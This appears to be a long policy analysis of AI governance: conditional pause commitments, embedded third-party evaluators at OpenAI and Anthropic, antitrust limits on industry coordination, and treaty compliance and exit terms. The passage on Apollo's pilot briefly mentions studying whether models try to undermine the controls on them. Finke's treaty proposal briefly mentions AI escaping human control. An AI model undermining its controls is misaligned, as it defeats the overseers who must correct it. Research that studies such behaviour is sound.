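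The moratorium gave negotiators time, but they did not reach a treaty, mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy made a narrower promise, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within seven weeks the three governments had agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Kennedy's promise probably helped, but so did the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn and public alarm about radioactive fallout.

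This history is moderately encouraging for a promise between the United States and China, because rivals kept an unenforced promise for years and later made part of it binding. But each rival could detect the other's atmospheric tests without entering its territory. A training run produces no fallout, so a government could break a promise to limit training without anyone abroad noticing. It could also keep the promise while preparing to race as soon as the promise ended.

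### Promises that depend on what a rival does

Eisenhower and Kennedy both made *conditional commitments*, which take effect only if named others do the same. In a unilateral commitment, a company or government promises to hold back whatever its rivals do. Two developers with the payoffs described earlier show when each kind of promise works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
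| Developer races | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If a lone racer gets 2, each developer wants to hold back only if its rival does. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is one half, so a developer does better by racing if its rival is more likely than not to race.

Under a verified conditional promise, each developer has to hold back only once inspectors confirm that the other is holding back, so neither has to guess what the other will do. Even a unilateral promise would work if the rival fully believed it, because the rival would also prefer 3 to 2.

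If a lone racer gets 4, it gains 1 by breaking the promise. To deter this, inspections need to be backed by a penalty above 1, or above 2 if inspectors catch only half of all breaches.

Fast detection can partly replace a penalty. Suppose the rival starts racing again as soon as inspectors discover a breach. A developer that races alone for a share *f* of the period gets 4 for that share and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3*f* in total. That is less than 3 if inspectors discover the breach before two-thirds of the period has passed. But this assumes the rival can catch up. If a short lead were enough to win permanently, inspectors would discover the breach too late, and only a very large penalty or physical control of the chips would help.

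### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for more capable models. With narrow exceptions, the promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic removed it in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

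The change makes sense if racing alone is worth 4, because the old promise could have left Anthropic with nothing while giving its competitors no reason to stop. If racing alone is worth only 2, a promise that competitors believed might have persuaded them to hold back too. Anthropic never announced a pause under the promise, so nobody found out which was true.

The replacement doesn't offer competitors much either. It depends on Anthropic's lead, so a competitor that slowed down could not be sure that Anthropic would do the same. A true conditional commitment would name the other companies, set a limit on training, and specify who must verify that everyone complies. Competitors would then know what they had to do to get Anthropic to stop.

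SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because it lets companies decide how much risk to accept. The episode is a setback for supporters of binding rules, but it also strengthens their argument. One of the companies most willing to promise a pause concluded that it could not keep that promise alone, which is a good reason for governments to impose the same rule on all companies.

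### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that proposed three steps. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The one specific promise the essay drew from a competitor therefore concerned evaluators, not the pace of development.

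Evaluators inside each company could still make coordination possible later, because a developer won't slow down unless it can find out whether its competitors have too. Companies have checked each other on a small scale before. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported. But those models were already public, so neither company learned what the other was training.

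### Whether the two companies have kept the promise on evaluators

OpenAI has kept part of its promise. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

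Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

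*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the pilots fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised evaluators. The evaluators can't use Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be the most useful check for a competitor or government considering relying on those commitments.

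OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). It may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know when OpenAI has kept something back.

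Employees may still hesitate to speak openly to evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. All three have since described the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic promised Faculty access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But Anthropic pays for the work, and it runs a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business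 with the developer they assess, a standard that Faculty seems not to meet.

The right to publish has been the hardest issue for both companies. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

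In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised access to outside evaluators. By late November, neither had publicly shown that an outsider had that access. OpenAI had given more detail about its arrangements. Anthropic had promised more access, but in October it was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report it. A law could settle the dispute by specifying what evaluators may see and publish, and by requiring someone other than the developer to choose them.

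### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law could prevent an agreement to slow down, even if evaluators could confirm that everyone had done so. American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a court might treat a joint limit on training new models as such a restriction. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. In 2021 the EU fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

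Those companies had agreed to delay something that protected the public, while AI developers would be delaying something they considered dangerous. But a safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that Congress, not the society, decides whether competition is good for the public.

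A public conditional promise is safer than a private deal but still carries legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a competitor how the two companies could end a price war. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the competitor had not accepted it. A developer would want legal advice before publicly offering to stop training if three named competitors did the same.

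Antitrust law gives companies more freedom to share safety research, agree on testing standards or jointly ask the government for a law than to agree on limits among themselves. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took a legally safer approach by appealing to the US government. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law and have a regulator stop companies from using them to fix prices or shut out competitors. A treaty would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each government would set the limit by law and developers would not need to agree on it themselves.

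## Whether early support turns into compliance

A treaty limit on AI would make people safer only if governments and companies kept to it after it was signed. States obey most of the treaties they join, but they tend to join ones that require little they weren't already planning to do. Good compliance may therefore mean only that a treaty was easy to keep.

### Why good compliance can mean little

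By the early 1990s a group of legal and political scholars had concluded that states generally complied with international agreements, and that penalties had little to do with it. They blamed most failures on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected economic and social change, and recommended better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was good but did not accept the recommendations. They compared judging agreements by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses 75 per cent less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

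Downs and colleagues argued that deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. Each can answer a violation by raising its own tariffs again. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Governments that won't take on the burden of enforcement will therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them.

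Several of their cases fit this account. SALT II would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil as international limits allowed. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry.

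Downs and colleagues also cite research that called the Montreal Protocol largely symbolic, because producers were already prepared to make the cuts it required. That judgement fits the original text better than the later amendments, which required a complete phase-out. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. But negotiators can't write a change in ideas into a treaty the way they can write in a penalty.

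Later research supports this. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties have often fallen short of their aims, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement was the main feature drafters could change to make treaties more effective.

### A test on currency rules

Political scientists have used data on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding treaty to try to measure how much a treaty changes behaviour. A state that accepts the article promises to let people pay for foreign goods and services without currency restrictions. The IMF doesn't directly reward states for accepting the article or punish them for refusing.

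Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed imposed restrictions in 26 per cent of the years she observed, compared with 76 per cent for states that hadn't. Much of this difference arose before signing. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only once it had removed most of its restrictions.

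Von Stein's statistical model estimates which states sign and whether signatories and other states then restrict payments. It allows for hidden causes, such as a government's belief in free markets, that make a state both more willing to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. After adjusting for these causes, she found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that the article mostly screened out states that weren't serious, because they found it too burdensome to qualify.

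Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government that joins usually intends to comply, but a later crisis may tempt it to break the rule, and the risk to its reputation then gives it a reason not to. Some governments may also lift restrictions in order to join, in which case the treaty caused part of the change they made beforehand.

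They also disputed the statistics. When they removed the allowance for hidden causes from von Stein's model, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. They traced most of the remaining gap between her results and Simmons's earlier ones to other choices, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins then compared countries that signed with similar countries that didn't. They matched them on their restrictions over the previous four years and on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories.

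| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| All signatories and non-signatories, with no adjustment | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons's original study, 2000 | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after signing |

The last estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points. It also covers only one year after signing, and matching can't remove unmeasured differences. But both sides found some short-term effect, so the claim that treaties merely record what states already wanted is too strong. How long the effect lasts is less clear. An AI treaty might also have a weaker effect than Article VIII, because Article VIII concerns finance, one of the two areas in which treaties have done best.

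### What this means for early inclusion

Companies that helped write a rule may comply because they made it workable, or because they added exceptions that they later use. A high compliance rate could result from either.

Suppose developers already test each model for four months. A strict treaty requires six months, but only half of the developers comply and the rest still test for four, so average testing rises by one month. Under a treaty that developers helped write, the requirement is four and a half months and everyone complies. Compliance is twice as high, but average testing rises by only half a month.

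Researchers would therefore need to record what companies did before the talks began as well as whether they later complied. They would also need to know who asked for each exception and who used it. This information is hard to get for most treaties, but the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention provides some of it.

### The American law of 1998

The American chemical industry helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then campaigned for its ratification, but inspectors could not use those rules at private plants until Congress passed a law. The Senate approved a bill in May 1997, a month after it approved the treaty. Congress then attached the bill to sanctions over missile aid to Iran, and President Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act passed that October as part of a large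 spending law.

The United States issued detailed regulations at the end of 1999, and international inspectors began visiting American commercial plants in 2000. It should have declared those plants to the inspectorate in May 1997, so it was in breach of a treaty that its industry supported for about three years.

The Act also narrowed what the United States had agreed to. It lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty lets a member limit what inspectors see at a sensitive site, but not refuse a challenge inspection. The Act also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country, although the treaty provides for analysis at approved laboratories abroad. It excuses companies from reporting some chemicals that occur only in low concentrations or as by-products in waste.

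Companies benefited most clearly from the exemptions for low concentrations and by-products, and the treaty left governments some room to make such exemptions. Senators were probably more responsible for the more damaging exceptions. The ban on exporting samples was one of the conditions the Senate attached in 1997, and the president's power of refusal addresses the fears of defence hawks rather than manufacturers. But companies also had a reason to welcome the sample ban, because it protects trade secrets. On balance, the law suggests that the opponents whom negotiators had not won over early did more to weaken the treaty than the industry that had helped write it.

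The practical harm has been limited so far. Inspectors visit American plants routinely, and presidents appear never to have used the power to refuse. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection of another, so nobody has tested the exception where it matters most.

American compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention also illustrates the problem of selection, since countries may join treaties that require what they already plan to do. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, but in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the stockpile. Inspections of private plants are better evidence that the treaty changed behavior, because companies would have been very unlikely to invite foreign inspectors in without it.

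A similar American law for AI might let the president refuse inspection of any data centre and keep all test results inside the country. China could then copy both exceptions, and neither government would learn much about the other. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on the main terms of the national laws alongside the treaty. They could also count a country's ratification only once its law was in force, much as the IMF waited for countries to lift their restrictions before encouraging them to sign.

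### Where compliance depends on developers

A government can take many of the steps towards compliance alone, but at some of them it would struggle without help from the companies it regulates:

| Step | What a government can do alone | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a national law | Create duties, powers of inspection and penalties | No formal consent, though their opposition could delay or weaken the law |
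| Build a capable regulator | Provide money and hire staff | Technical advice, and models on which to practise |
| Collect records | Track chip sales and large data centres | Honest logs of what each training run used and produced |
| Give inspectors access | Authorise entry and punish obstruction | Staff who can explain the systems, and the same models the company really uses |
| Protect trade secrets | Punish inspectors who leak | A precise list of what is secret |

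A reluctant company could do the most harm in how it handles records and access. A court can order a developer to let inspectors into a building, but inspectors who don't know how the company organises its training may not notice that it split one large run into several smaller ones. A company could also hand over accurate records so slowly, or in such quantity, that the regulator learned nothing in time. Fines for late or misleading records would help, as would protecting employees who report them.

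This dependence affects whether rivals will consent to a treaty. If American developers are the only ones who can show what they have trained, China has to trust those companies as well as the US government. Oil tanker rules suggest a partial solution. Officials had found it very hard to catch crews discharging oil at sea, but they could easily check whether a ship had the right tanks. An AI treaty could similarly have more rules about chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, and fewer about what developers do with them. That would require less cooperation from developers and more from chip makers and data-centre owners.

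Rules that protect trade secrets need limits too, because a company that is allowed to label anything secret can hide a violation. An independent official could settle such disputes within a few days, so that companies couldn't postpone inspections by claiming secrecy.

### When regulators give way

Even a government that starts by enforcing a treaty may later let companies ignore it. Some treaty proposals rely on national regulators acting independently of politicians. This is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to ministries and the Communist Party, and local governments do much of the daily enforcement. Local officials advance their careers through growth and investment, so they have reasons to protect a successful AI company in their city. They could warn it of inspections, delay them, or help it present a more favourable safety assessment.

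Something like this happened with air pollution. After China adopted a national clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in industrial provinces such as Hebei protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and interfering with monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

China's civil nuclear industry may be a more promising model. Its regulators also work under party-led ministries, but they have technical expertise, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese facilities. An AI treaty could therefore require regulators to be competent and subject to outside checks instead of formally independent. But central control wouldn't help if the leadership decided to evade the treaty.

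American regulators can also defer to the companies they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because the company had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with few specialists would be similarly tempted to let developers check their own systems. Regulators' formal independence isn't secure in the United States either. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major regulations to the White House for review.

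State and local governments in the United States also compete for data centres, often with tax breaks. They would have less influence over enforcement than their Chinese counterparts if a federal agency did the inspecting, but members of Congress from those states could still press the agency to be lenient with a large employer. A developer could also weaken enforcement by challenging each order in court until the regulator ran out of money or patience.

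The main difference is that more people in the United States can expose a weak regulator, including journalists, opposition politicians and state officials. California's frontier AI law shows that a state can also act when the federal government doesn't. Chinese officials have less to fear from outsiders, though the central leadership can discipline a local government quickly once it decides to. Each country therefore has reason to doubt the other's regulator and ask for foreign inspections there, but neither wants to admit foreign inspectors itself.

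### When a new government leaves

A government can also stop complying openly, by withdrawing. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. It left the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the treaty. It left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and began to leave again in 2025.

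The Senate approved the missile-defence treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and the United States stayed in each for about three decades. President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and the first American withdrawal took effect four years after the agreement entered into force. This fits the view that broad early support makes a commitment last, but three treaties are too few to prove it. The two arms treaties may have both won more support and lasted longer because they suited American interests better.

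Even strong early support fades if circumstances change. China might stop needing foreign chips, or a new American government might expect its developers to gain a decisive lead. Negotiators therefore have to plan for a member wanting to leave.

### Whether clear exit terms help

Drafters have given little thought to how an AI agreement should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this for a cap on the computing power used in training, assuming that China and all NATO members have signed. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies a result that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

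Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

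He bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up if it suddenly obtained enough chips. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short for a notice period, since about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had longer ones. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

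Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date lets developers prepare to race as soon as the limits expire. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, shows how this can happen. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. Japan's navy had started designing the Yamato, one of the two largest battleships ever built, while the limits still applied, and construction began within a year of the treaty's end.

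Finke's plan also favors any government that wants the cap to end, because that government only has to reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Drafters could instead extend the cap automatically unless most members, including both the United States and China, voted to end it. That would protect the cap better, but cautious governments might hesitate to join.

The case for a clear exit is that it limits how much a government loses if joining turns out to be a mistake. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that frontier AI is dangerous enough for the government to gain 3 units from a treaty, and a 40 per cent chance that it will lose 5. Without an exit, its expected result is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so it stays out. If it could leave after losing only 1, its expected result would be 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, and it would join.

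But its rival could leave too. If the rival's sudden departure would leave the government worse off by a further 4, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of that departure is below 35 per cent. An exit clause therefore attracts a government that fears being trapped in the agreement, but it may put off a government that fears its rival will leave. The United States and China probably have both of these fears.

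Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, and thinks they are more likely to violate one that restricts them too much. He doesn't test either claim. In his survey, North Korea is the only state to have used the exit clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the ozone treaties. So exit clauses don't usually cause treaties to collapse. But the survey doesn't show whether the clauses persuaded any state to join, because states might have joined without them.

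For AI, the length of the notice period probably matters more than whether members can withdraw at all. A member that leaves a training cap may already own enough chips to start a large run at once, while the others first have to discover its plans and restart their own work. If members had to keep inspectors in place and obey the cap throughout the notice period, a sudden exit would be less useful, and a government might more readily accept its rival's right to withdraw.
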